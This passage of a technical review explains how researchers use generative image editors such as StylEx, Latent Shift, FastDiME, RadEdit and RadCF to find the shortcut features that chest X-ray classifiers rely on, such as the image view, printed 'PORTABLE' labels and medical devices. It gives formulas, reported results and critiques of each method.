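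This result is good for a classifier meant to identify the view, but it is a warning for disease classifiers, because the view was still easy to detect after the text was removed. A network can learn to associate AP images with illness without seeing the letters "AP". Developers therefore need to combine text removal with remedies that address the acquisition type, such as weighting the training images or comparing AUCs within portable and upright images. AutoQC helps more by recording the view of every image, which hospital headers often omit, than by erasing the text.

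## Editing images along features a classifier responds to

Swapping or planting a mark can only test a clue that someone already suspects. DeGrave and colleagues tried the side markers because heat maps had highlighted them. When the clue is unknown, researchers can start from the classifier. They train an image generator to redraw real X-rays, search for changes that alter the classifier's score, and look at the redrawn images to see what changed.

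### Why a heat map is not enough

If a heat map highlights the collarbones, the classifier may be responding to their height, their density, a tube that crosses them or text printed just above the shoulder, and the map could look the same in all four cases. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that heat maps also work badly for features with no particular location, such as size or colour. An overexposed X-ray is darker all over, so no region would stand out.

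Heat maps can also be hard to reconcile with a classifier's performance. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of map with experts' outlines of pneumothorax. The classifier had an AUC of 0.78, but the overlap between map and outline was only 0.01 to 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Either the classifier was using something other than the pneumothorax, or the maps or outlines were wrong, and the overlap cannot show which.

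A counterfactual image gives more information because it shows the same patient with a change, such as a larger heart, and the classifier's scores before and after can be compared. Such images are hard to make because adjusting whichever pixels raise the score fastest usually produces an image that looks unchanged to a person. Generators avoid this by restricting edits to those that keep the image looking like a real X-ray. *RoentMod* (2025) and other newer editors use diffusion models for this. StylEx, the system introduced in *Explaining in Style*, is designed to change one feature at a time, unlike DeGrave and colleagues' CycleGAN.

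### How StylEx works

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers, six for eye photographs and two for chest X-rays. They first trained each classifier, C, and then froze it. Three more networks then trained together on the same images:

- An encoder, E, turns an X-ray x into a list of numbers.
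- A generator, G, receives those numbers and the classifier's output C(x), converts them into several thousand style coordinates, and draws an image x′ from them. Each coordinate controls some aspect of the picture.
- A discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is real and not redrawn.

The encoder and generator minimise the following quantity, while the discriminator maximises it:

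L_adv + 0.1 · L_rec + 0.1 · L_cls

The adversarial loss is the standard one for such generators, averaged over the images:

L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x′))

It is high when the discriminator can tell real images from redrawn ones, so the generator lowers it by drawing realistic X-rays. The reconstruction loss keeps the redrawn image close to the original:

L_rec = |x − x′| + LPIPS(x, x′)

Its first term is the difference in pixel brightness. The second, LPIPS, compares the responses of a standard image network to the two pictures, which is closer to how similar they look to a person. Finally, the classifier loss compares the classifier's predictions for the two images:

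L_cls = KL(C(x), C(x′))

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is 0 if the classifier gives both images a 90% chance of being abnormal, and 0.37 if it gives the redrawn image only 50%.

A generator trained without the classifier may leave out the details the classifier relies on. *Explaining in Style* tested this with a classifier for a diabetic eye disease whose signs are small. When StylEx was trained with the classifier, changing up to ten style coordinates reversed the classifier's decision on every retinal image in the test. When the generator was trained without it, no decision could be reversed, because the generator drew every retina as healthy.

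Once the generator is trained, a search finds the coordinates that matter to the classifier. Lang and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Start with 5,952 style coordinates and drop the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes.
2. Raise each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations, then lower it by the same amount, in 1,000 images (500 from each class).
3. Count the images in which the classifier's probability changes by more than 0.15. Keep the coordinate if the share is above roughly 10% in both classes or 20% in one. The researchers adjusted this cut-off by hand to leave about ten coordinates per classifier.
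4. Drop any coordinate whose effect is inconsistent. If raising it makes one class more likely, lowering it has to make the other class more likely.

This comes to about 7.8 million redrawn images for one classifier. Eight coordinates passed for the abnormality classifier and nine for the race classifier. Lang and colleagues call these coordinates attributes.

Four standard deviations is a large change. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, only about 1 X-ray in 30,000 lies that far above the average. The search may therefore find features that affect the classifier only at levels almost never seen in hospital X-rays. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large shifts can produce unrealistic images.

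In the last step, people have to interpret the coordinates, which are unlabeled. The panel for chest X-rays had seven members, including a radiologist, two machine learning engineers and two epidemiologists. For each attribute, they watched five animated examples at a time, with the classifier's scores alongside. The radiologist described what was changing, and the panel then discussed why that change might help the classifier. For lack of time, they considered only three attributes per chest X-ray classifier, which one expert had chosen because they were clearly visible, different from one another and physiologically plausible.

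### Heart size, mediastinum and exposure

The abnormality classifier had an AUC of 0.969. Its training images came from hospitals in five Indian cities and from ChestX-ray14. The panel discussed three attributes that raised the classifier's score.

In one, the left border of the heart moved outwards, as happens when heart failure or high blood pressure enlarges the left ventricle. In another, the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, became wider, or the bulge of the aorta at its upper left became more prominent. Both are recognised signs of disease, so they serve as a check on the method, which should be able to find an enlarged heart.

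The panel considered whether portable imaging could explain the wider mediastinum, because a bedside view can exaggerate its width. They thought this unlikely because the heart did not also get larger. This argument is weaker than it seems because StylEx is designed to separate features that normally occur together. One coordinate may widen the mediastinum and another enlarge the heart, even if the classifier learned both from portable images.

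The paper contradicts itself on the third attribute, exposure. According to the results section, overexposed, darker images had higher abnormality scores, but the abstract links abnormality to underexposure and the discussion links it to low exposure. The contradiction appears in both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 published version. The results section is probably right, because it agrees with the panel's notes and describes the images as darker, as overexposed X-rays are. Anyone repeating the work should still test both higher and lower exposure.

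The panel's main explanation was that portable images vary more in exposure and usually show sicker patients. Their notes add that portable images are more likely to be overexposed but can also be underexposed, so the explanation could fit either version of the result. However, if unusual exposure in either direction had raised the score, the coordinate would probably have failed the consistency check in step 4. For the explanation to hold, the portable images in the training data would therefore need to be darker on average, not just more variable, which could be checked by measuring them.

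The panel mentioned other possible explanations, including changes in hospital procedure over time and the tendency of digital images to be darker than older film. The mixture of sources is another possibility. ChestX-ray14 has an unusually high share of abnormal images, so if its images were also darker than the Indian ones, exposure would help the classifier even if no portable machine were involved. Zhang and colleagues had shown how much contrast alone can reveal in a carelessly combined dataset.

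### Collarbones in the race classifier

Lang and colleagues' other chest X-ray classifier predicted whether patients had described themselves as Black, using images from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* had shown that networks can predict it accurately. In that study, body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, so body size did not explain the networks' accuracy. Lang and colleagues used a similar method and reached an AUC of 0.961.

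The panel again discussed three attributes. More conspicuous bones raised the classifier's score for Black race, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it. Collarbones often appear above the tops of the lungs in portable AP images and lower in standard PA images, so the classifier might have been using the view to predict race.

At first the direction seemed wrong. Black patients in the US are admitted to hospital more often, so the panel expected them to have more bedside images, and therefore higher collarbones. But in this dataset they had fewer AP images than White patients:

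| Patient group | AP images | PA images | AP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79,752 | 25,292 | 75.9% |
| Asian | 3,757 | 1,450 | 72.1% |
| Black | 16,015 | 7,232 | 68.9% |
| Hispanic | 5,136 | 2,625 | 66.1% |

Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a shorter article with the same title, say this confirms that the shares run in the direction the attribute implies. The result supports the explanation, since the counts could have gone the other way. But the panel had used hospital admission rates to predict the opposite direction, so the view might have seemed a reasonable explanation whatever the result.

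The share of AP images was also too similar across groups for the view to explain much, at 68.9% for Black patients and 75.1% for the other three groups combined. Sorting by view alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, far below the classifier's 0.961. PA images also tend to show larger lungs, so a classifier that treated the PA view as a sign of Black race should have given larger lungs a higher score, but the lung attribute showed the opposite. The view may contribute a little, but something else must account for most of the classifier's performance.

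The shares may also not hold for the whole hospital. Across all four groups, 74% of Lang and colleagues' images were AP, while portable AP images make up 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Lang and colleagues took patients' race from admission records and describe their data as coming from critical care units, which may explain the higher figure. The shares in the table are of images, not patients, so a few people with long stays in intensive care could shift them. The panel recommended checking where the images were taken and how many each patient had.

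Fully explaining how the race classifier works would not show that disease classifiers use race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a disease classifier on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and trained only a new last layer to predict race from its internal features. This layer reached an AUC of 0.639. A network trained to detect disease therefore seems to keep much less information about race than one trained to predict race, although the two studies used different test images.

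Sutariya and Petersen then tried removing the area around the lungs before training. On CheXpert images, cropping to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the average AUC for disease (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the average AUC for disease to 0.696. They suggest that networks may use the artificial edges of a mask, which cropping avoids.

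### Simpler and faster editors

Training StylEx took eight days on four of Google's specialised processors for each generator. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 method, Latent Shift, needs much less machinery. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a list of numbers z and rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains without the classifier, so it can be used with any existing one. To edit an image, the method changes z in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest:

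x′ = G(z + λ · ∂C(G(z))/∂z)

Here G is the network that rebuilds the image, and λ sets the size and direction of the change. Negative values of λ remove the features behind a prediction. A short animation of the images over a range of λ shows, for example, a heart shrinking as the score for an enlarged heart falls.

The method changes every feature the classifier responds to at once, so it doesn't separate a heart from a pacemaker, which StylEx tries to do. But researchers can use it to compare classifiers. With the same autoencoder, one classifier for an enlarged heart responded mostly to one side of the heart, and another responded to both sides.

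To test whether these animations help doctors, Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong. The radiologists saw each prediction once with standard heat maps and once with the animation, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. The animations raised confidence by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 for wrong ones (p = 0.57), so there was no sign that they helped the radiologists catch errors.

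*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the results of the same study by condition. The animations worked best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port, a small device for giving drugs, for a mass. The animation made this obvious because the port shrank as the score fell.

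One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the 224 by 224 pixel images were too coarse to show the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. A tube is easier to see at that size, so low resolution may contribute to the shortcut.

In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) used a version of StylEx on CheXpert images. They combined its 3,040 style coordinates into directions that capture the main ways the generator's images vary, and tested the top eight directions instead of every coordinate. The search took 5 minutes instead of 12 hours, and the edits reversed the classifier's decision almost as often, in 91% to 95% of images compared with 94% to 96%.

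The faster method was worse at separating features. Radiologists examined ten healthy X-rays after edits along the three strongest directions for each disease. They found most of the expected signs, but a single direction often added several at once. One edit that raised the score for an enlarged heart also added a pacemaker. The classifier may well have used pacemakers, as Sourget and colleagues' heat maps suggested for networks trained on PadChest. But patients with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, so a direction based on how images vary could add both even if the classifier responded only to the heart.

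### Testing the panel's explanation

Editing an image along the exposure attribute changes the abnormality classifier's score. To conclude that exposure caused the change, we have to assume that the edit altered nothing else important. To conclude that portable imaging explains it, we also have to assume that portable images in the training data were darker and more often abnormal, and that the classifier learned this link. Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to establish causes, and they present the panel's explanation as a hypothesis.

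*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the more general objection that using a generator to explain a classifier uses one black box to explain another. A change in the image may reflect what the classifier responds to, what the generator has learned about typical X-rays, or a quirk of the search. The paper proposes building the edits from evidence taken directly from the classifier, without a separate generator, so that each change can be traced back to the classifier.

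Unlike most features, exposure can be tested without a generator. A few lines of code can darken or lighten a real X-ray and leave every bone and printed letter in place. If the score rises as the image darkens, the classifier is using brightness or the contrast that changes with it. If it doesn't, the StylEx edit probably changed something else as well. Running this test separately on AP and PA images would show whether exposure matters within each view. Lang and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each view, which would keep the classifiers from using the view as a clue, but exposure would still vary within each view.

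Testing the link to portable imaging requires a different method, which Lang and colleagues used with their eye classifiers. They trained several of them to predict sex and age as well as disease, so that they could see whether an edit changed those predictions too. For one classifier, thicker eyeliner raised the scores for both low haemoglobin and female sex. This supports the panel's view that makeup was a proxy for sex, since low haemoglobin is more common in women. The abnormality classifier had no such extra outputs. If it had also been trained to predict the view, the researchers could have checked whether darkening an image raised the score for an AP view.

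A separate classifier for the view could do the same job. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, feed images edited for one classifier into others and calculate

relative change = [A(x′) − A(x)] / [C(x′) − C(x)]

where C is the classifier used to make the edit, A is the other classifier, x is the redrawn image before the edit and x′ is the image after it. Suppose an exposure edit raises the abnormality score from 0.40 to 0.60 and the score for an AP view from 0.50 to 0.66. The relative change is 0.8, which means that the two classifiers respond to much the same change. A value near 0 would count against the portable-imaging explanation.

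The tests used photographs of faces and birds, not X-rays. In one example, deliberately mixing a classifier for arched eyebrows into one for smiling raised the relative change between smiling and eyebrows from 0.01 to 0.97. A strong correlation in the training labels did not always carry over to the classifier. Being male and having a big nose often went together in the data, but edits for one had little effect on the score for the other.

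Even a high relative change would not be conclusive, because both classifiers might respond to darkness for unrelated reasons. A more convincing test would be to retrain the abnormality classifier on data in which the view no longer predicts abnormality, and check whether its response to exposure weakens.

### Why the search may miss small text

None of the six attributes the panel discussed was a printed mark. This is weak evidence that the classifiers did not use text, because StylEx could miss text at several stages.

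The generator might not draw the text at all. In Lang and colleagues' 512 by 512 pixel images, a word 80 pixels wide and 16 high would cover less than 0.5% of the area, so blurring it would add little to the reconstruction loss. The same letters would be 8 pixels high in Atad and colleagues' smaller images and 7 in Cohen and colleagues'. At that size a word may be only a pale smudge, but a classifier could still use it.

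If the classifier relies on the word "PORTABLE", the classifier loss should help keep the generator from leaving it out, because doing so would change the score. But the loss only requires the score to stay the same. Because the generator also receives the original score as an input, it could leave out the word and compensate by darkening the image slightly or enlarging the heart. A person looking at the edits would then see changes in exposure or heart size, even though the original score depended on the text.

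Even if the generator draws the word, the search may miss it. Changing one coordinate at a time would miss a word that takes several coordinates to add or remove. A mark that affects the score in only 5% of images would fall below the cut-off. An expert who selects physiologically plausible attributes also has a reason to reject a change in the lettering.

A simple check is to compare the classifier's score on each original image with its score on the redrawn image before any edit. In Cohen and colleagues' study, redrawing alone lowered the average score by 0.12 for images with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it. One classifier's average score for pleural effusion fell from 0.54 to 0.32 in patients who had the condition. The autoencoder had evidently lost information that the classifiers used and that later edits could not restore.

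Researchers could make this comparison separately for images with and without printed text. If redrawing changed the scores much more for images with text, they would have good reason to suspect that the generator had lost a clue the classifier was using. They could test this by erasing the text from the original images.

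## Adding or removing one feature with a diffusion model

Researchers use StylEx and similar editors to look for clues that nobody has identified yet. To test a feature they already suspect, such as a chest drain or a printed word, they need to change only that feature in a real X-ray. Several teams have built editors for this purpose from diffusion models.

### How a diffusion model edits an image

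A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. When a_t is 0.64, x_t is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate a new X-ray, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, until a clean image is left.

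To edit a real X-ray, the program adds only part of the noise and then denoises the image. The ribs and the outline of the heart survive, and the network redraws the finer detail. Adding more noise allows larger edits but makes the result less like the original patient.

Left to itself, the network would redraw a similar X-ray, so something has to steer it. One option is a written prompt. The network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

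ε = ε_none + w · (ε_prompt − ε_none)

A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Another option is a classifier that detects the feature. At each step, the program nudges the image in the direction that makes the classifier more likely to report the feature as present, or as absent. Either method can be combined with a region mask M, which limits where the picture may change:

x_t ← M · x_t(edited) + (1 − M) · x_t(original)

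Outside the mask, this puts back the original image with the matching amount of noise.

Many of these models edit a compressed version of the image, as Latent Shift does, so an edit aimed at the lungs may also blur small text in a corner.

### The test, applied to a printed word

A test of whether a classifier uses the word "PORTABLE" could run as follows:

1. Choose the feature and collect images in which its presence is known. Here these would be portable images that carry the word, from patients with and without the disease.
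2. Edit the feature. Draw a box around the word, let the diffusion model fill the box, and copy every pixel outside it from the original.
3. Confirm the edit. Text-recognition software and a person who doesn't know which images have been edited should both find no lettering in the box.
4. Run the classifier on both versions of each image and average the change in its score.
5. Make an edit of the same size elsewhere, for example in a corner without text, and compare the two changes.

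Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.50 to images with the word and 0.10 to images without it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays. Erasing the word would lower the score by 0.40 on every portable image, and the control edit would leave it unchanged. If both edits lowered the score by 0.40, the classifier would be reacting to the repair.

The reverse test, adding the word to upright images, doesn't need a diffusion model because any graphics program can print text. Erasing a word from a plain dark corner may not need one either. Diffusion models are more useful for features that lie over the anatomy, such as a wire across the heart, or that affect the whole picture, such as the AP view. The experiments most similar to the "PORTABLE" test edited features of these kinds.

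### Removing and adding pacemakers and drains

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, built an editor called FastDiME and used it to remove and add medical devices. A classifier trained to detect the device steers the edit, and a second classifier, which diagnoses the disease, is the one under test. For X-rays, the editor tries to minimise

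L_device + 50 · |x − x′|

where the first term is low when the device classifier gives the desired answer and the second is the difference in pixels between the original x and the edited image x′.

The device classifier needs a clean image to judge, but halfway through an edit the image is still noisy. An earlier method, DiME, dealt with this by denoising the image completely at every step, so the number of calculations grew with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one calculation by rearranging the noise formula:

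x̄_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̄) / √a_t

where ε̄ is the noise the network predicts. The estimate is blurred at first but good enough to steer by. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took DiME 12 hours and 10 minutes and FastDiME 46 minutes, which is 16 times as fast. The 20-fold gain that Weng and colleagues advertise matches a version without a mask, which took 36 minutes.

FastDiME makes its own mask, which Weng and colleagues call self-optimised. In the second half of the process, when the estimates are sharper, it compares each one with the original X-ray, marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, enlarges the marked areas a little and restores everything else. On CheXpert images, the mask reduced the total change in pixels by 17%, and pacemakers were removed just as convincingly, judging by the device classifier. But the mask covers whatever the editor is changing, so it may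 include the heart if the editor has begun to reshape it along with the pacemaker.

Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for an enlarged heart on three sets of CheXpert images. Pacemakers appeared in all diseased patients in the first set, three quarters in the second and half in the third, which was balanced. They did the same for pneumothorax and chest drains in NIH images. Then, in a balanced test set, they removed the device from each image that had one and added one to each image that had none.

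| Disease and device | Diseased training patients with the device | AUC, test data with the same link | AUC, balanced test data | Average size of change in score | Change after removing device | Change after adding device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
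| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The classifiers trained on balanced data are a useful baseline because the pacemaker was of little use for predicting the label in their training data. Editing the pacemaker still changed their scores by an average of 0.12 in one direction or the other, but the rises and falls cancelled out. When the pacemaker and the label were perfectly linked in training, the classifiers' scores changed much more, and in the direction expected if they used the pacemaker as a shortcut.

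Adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. One likely reason is that FastDiME did not fully remove many of the drains. In a separate check on images with devices, removing the device changed the device classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. Without this check, someone could conclude from the 0.04 drop that the classifier being tested hardly used drains.

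Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers and text markers often occur together, a lower AUC on balanced data cannot show which of them the classifier used, whereas an edit can if it changes the pacemaker and leaves the text alone. They did not make edits of the same size elsewhere in the images, though the balanced classifiers partly make up for this. As with planted marks, the experimenters created the strong links themselves, so the results don't show how much ordinary classifiers rely on pacemakers.

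### Adding a disease and watching the other scores

A network can also use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. Many X-ray networks score a dozen findings at once, and such a network might raise all of its scores whenever a patient looks ill. *RoentMod* tests this by adding one finding to a normal X-ray and measuring the scores for the others. Its editor combines the generator RoentGen with a public image-editing program and needs no further training. Editing an image takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

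A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They considered 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two conditions. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made them more lenient.

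The researchers then tested four published networks on normal MIMIC-CXR images with one finding added. They converted each score to a percentile of that network's scores across the whole collection, because the networks' scores are distributed differently. In all four, adding one finding raised the scores for findings the researchers had not requested. The effect was especially strong in ELIXR-B, a large network from Google, whose percentiles for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. Ark+, another large network, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its percentiles for other findings by 20 to 58 points.

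Some of these increases may be correct. The readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images that were supposed to gain only edema, and in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other conditions. A network that detects an enlarged heart where the readers found one is correct. A rise in the hernia score after adding edema is more suspicious, since the two conditions are medically unrelated.

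The edited images had also passed through a generator, while the originals had not, so the comparison mixes the effect of the added finding with that of the generator. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector had separated RoentGen's images from real ones almost perfectly, and RoentMod uses the same generator. Both large networks tended to report edema whatever finding was added, which could be a response to the generator's texture. As with StylEx, a simple control would be to redraw each image without the edit, using a prompt for a normal X-ray, and check whether the edema score still rose.

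### When the editor has learned the same correlation

The unrequested enlarged hearts illustrate the main objection to these tests. A diffusion model learns from the same kind of hospital data as the classifier, so when it is used to remove the signs of a portable examination, it may also remove signs of lung disease. The classifier's score would then fall because of the missing disease, but the researchers would attribute the fall to the missing mark.

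Comparing classifiers on the same edits partly addresses the problem of accidental changes. In the pacemaker experiment, all three classifiers saw any accidental change to the heart, so such a change cannot easily explain why the one trained with a perfect link reacted so much more. The comparison still doesn't identify the exact cause. If the editor also removed a wire or a printed letter, the classifier might have been using that instead of the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues also trained their device classifier for X-rays only on patients with the disease, so that it could not learn to treat the disease as a sign of the device.

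In 2024, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, in *RadEdit*, proposed using two masks. An edit mask marks what should change and a keep mask marks what must not. The program first records the sequence of noise that would reproduce the original X-ray, then replays it with a new prompt. At each step it applies

ε = m_edit · ε_guided + (1 − m_edit) · ε_none

x ← m_keep · x_original + (1 − m_keep) · x

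where ε_guided is the noise prediction exaggerated by the prompt, with w set to 15, and x_original is the recorded version of the original at that step. The first line confines the prompt to the edit mask. The second undoes any change inside the keep mask. Areas in neither mask can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

According to Pérez-García and colleagues, editing requires more than one mask. A diffusion model used without masks to remove a pneumothorax may also remove the chest drain, because the two usually occur together. A method that generates its own mask may include the drain in it for the same reason. Restricting changes to the inside of a single mask can leave sharp edges.

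RadEdit reversed the pacemaker test by removing the disease and keeping the suspected shortcut. When it removed the signs of COVID-19 but kept the hospital's marks, a classifier trained on data from different hospitals still reported COVID-19. When it removed a pneumothorax but kept the drain, a classifier still reported a pneumothorax. A shortcut would explain both errors, but so would traces of the disease left by incomplete removal. To catch poor edits, RadEdit used a network trained on X-rays and reports to compare the change in the image with the change in its description, and discarded edits in which the two did not match well.

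The method assumes that the disease and the shortcut mostly appear in different parts of the image. That is reasonable for a word in the corner, but less so for a drain that runs through the collapsed part of a lung. The method also requires someone to supply the masks.

Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, used a second classifier instead of a mask. Their editor changes the disease while a detector for the suspected shortcut, or confounder, holds that feature in place. It minimises

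λ_c · L_class + λ_d · L_det + λ_p · L_perc

The first term is low when the edit changes the disease classifier's output, the second when it leaves the detector's output unchanged, and the third when the edited image still resembles the original. The λs set each term's weight.

In their first experiment, they printed a black dot in the centre of about 90% of the CheXpert images with pleural effusion and about 10% of the healthy ones. A classifier trained on these images recognised effusion in 97% of the patients whose images had a dot and 2.2% of those whose images did not. Without the detector, the editor often changed the classifier's answer just by adding or removing the dot, and it left the dot unchanged in only 26% of images. With the detector, it left the dot unchanged in 98%. For real support devices, the detector raised this share from 76% to 99%.

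These figures are less reassuring than they look because the same detector was used to guide the edits and evaluate them. The dot experiment is also puzzling, because the classifier made almost no use of effusion, yet the edits changed its output in every image while nearly always leaving the dot intact. The edits may have exaggerated the disease, or they may have contained faint patterns that affect a classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes small changes throughout the image.

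To test a mark this way, researchers would have to swap the roles, using one classifier to remove the mark and a disease detector to keep the disease unchanged. That detector would have to work without using the mark, but whether detectors use the mark is the question being tested.

### Pasting the edit into the original

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, measured how much of an editor's precision comes from its generator and how much from simply restoring the original pixels. Their system denoises two copies of the X-ray side by side, one with an instruction such as removing an effusion and one without. At each of 50 steps, a small network called a gate decides how much of each copy to use at every location. The system then pastes the result into the original:

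x′ = (1 − A) · x + A · y

where y is the generated image and A is a mask computed from the last 25 gates. Where A is 0, the original pixels remain.

The researchers trained a comparison version that had the pasting step but no gate during denoising. Both versions handled the same 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings, using MIMIC-CXR images from 1,200 patients. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, left other findings alone and looked sound. Two readers also judged the images for 240 of the requests without knowing which version had made each one.

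| Editor | Valid edits, 2,400 requests | Unrequested changes, 2,400 requests | Valid edits, blinded readers, 240 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and pasting | 93.5% | 0.8% | 93.3% |
| Pasting only | 91.8% | 1.4% | 91.7% |
| RadEdit, run by Afaq and Raza | 82.7% | 7.0% | 82.1% |

The gate helped slightly, by 1.7 percentage points on the full set (95% interval 0.6 to 2.8) and by four edits among the images the readers judged. Without the gate, pasting reduced the average error from 0.0340 to 0.0084 in areas that should not change. The full system's final error was 0.0075. With the gate but no pasting, only 86.9% of edits were valid.

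The gap between RadEdit and the new system may be partly due to training. Afaq and Raza trained their editor on pairs of X-rays from the same patients, taken before and after the kind of change being tested, whereas RadEdit is a general method. All the test images also came from the hospital that supplied the training data. The edits changed findings rather than marks, so the study does not show whether any classifier uses a shortcut.

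Its lesson for printed text is still useful, because a program that copies every pixel outside a small box from the original cannot have altered the lungs, whatever correlations the generator has learned. The objection then applies only to what is inside the box, and a control edit of the same size can show whether the repair itself affects the score. The box would have to include part of the chest for a pacemaker and the whole image for the AP view.

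### Changing the view

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited the view. A foundation image model is a large generator, trained on a broad collection of images, that others can adapt to their own purposes. Their system, RadCF, starts from a generator trained on CheXpert and adapts it to NIH images. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that moves between an image and noise along a smooth path, so it can run in both directions.

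The generator receives four facts about each X-ray: the view, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is an effusion. To edit an image, RadCF runs the path from image to noise with the true facts, changes one fact and runs the path back:

u = f⁻¹(x, facts), then x′ = f(u, changed facts)

The noise u is meant to carry everything about the patient that the four facts leave out. Adapting an existing generator takes fewer images than training one from scratch. When both were trained on 5% of the NIH training images, or about 5,000, the adapted system changed the view successfully in 99% of cases, compared with 68% for the one trained from scratch.

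Xing and colleagues then used the view edits to test for a shortcut. They selected NIH images to create ten levels of association between the view and pleural effusion. Effusion was more common in the PA images, the opposite of the pattern at most hospitals. At the weakest level, 18% of PA images and 10% of AP images showed an effusion, and at the strongest, 81% and 0.6%. Predicting effusion from the view alone would give an AUC of 0.58 at the weakest level and 0.96 at the strongest.

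They trained an effusion classifier at each level and counted how often its prediction changed when RadCF switched the view. The rate rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. As a control, they mirrored the images, shifted them slightly or altered their brightness and contrast. After these edits, the rate stayed flat across the levels, so the classifiers were not just becoming more sensitive to any disturbance. Their AUC on real images fell as the link grew stronger but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and a developer could not have identified the problem from those values.

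After RadCF switched the view, a separate effusion classifier agreed with the original label in 73% of images, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. Some of the changed answers may therefore be due to effusions that the editor added or removed. This would raise the rate of changed answers at every level but would not easily explain the steady increase.

Other things in the image may change along with the view, which is a harder problem. RadCF is given only four facts, and its method assumes that no unrecorded factor links them to the image. Portable AP images tend to have more tubes and the word "PORTABLE". An editor that has learned this could add tubes or smudged lettering when it switches an image to AP, and the measured effect of the view would then include theirs. Of these diffusion experiments, this one comes closest to testing the "PORTABLE" label,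 but none of them edited the label itself.

Combining the two edits would separate the effect of the word from that of the posture. Researchers could make four versions of each X-ray, showing the AP and PA views with and without the word. They would paste the same lettering into the corner of the versions with the word, and the same blank box into the others. If the classifier's score changed with the lettering within each view, the classifier would be using the word.

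RadCF also shows how much the confirmation step depends on the choice of classifier. Xing and colleagues used six published classifiers to check whether edits had added or removed an effusion. On identical images, the success rate ranged from 32% to 47%. The classifiers' results were largely consistent on which editing methods worked best, so such classifiers are better for comparing editing methods than for certifying a single edit.

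### Edits without a generator

If the doubts all concern the generator, researchers could try the method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, which doesn't use one. For each image that the classifier labels as diseased, the method covers parts of the image to find the smallest set of pixels that is enough for that classification. Given an image classified as healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and looks up that image's set of pixels. It then shifts the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy image towards the values of those pixels, step by step, until the classification changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

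The method changed the classifier's prediction in 85% of cases on brain scans and 67% on photographs of skin lesions, while keeping each image within a fixed distance of the original. Two generators made larger changes. The images one of them produced from different patients closely resembled each other, which suggests that it had learned one standard appearance for the diseased class.

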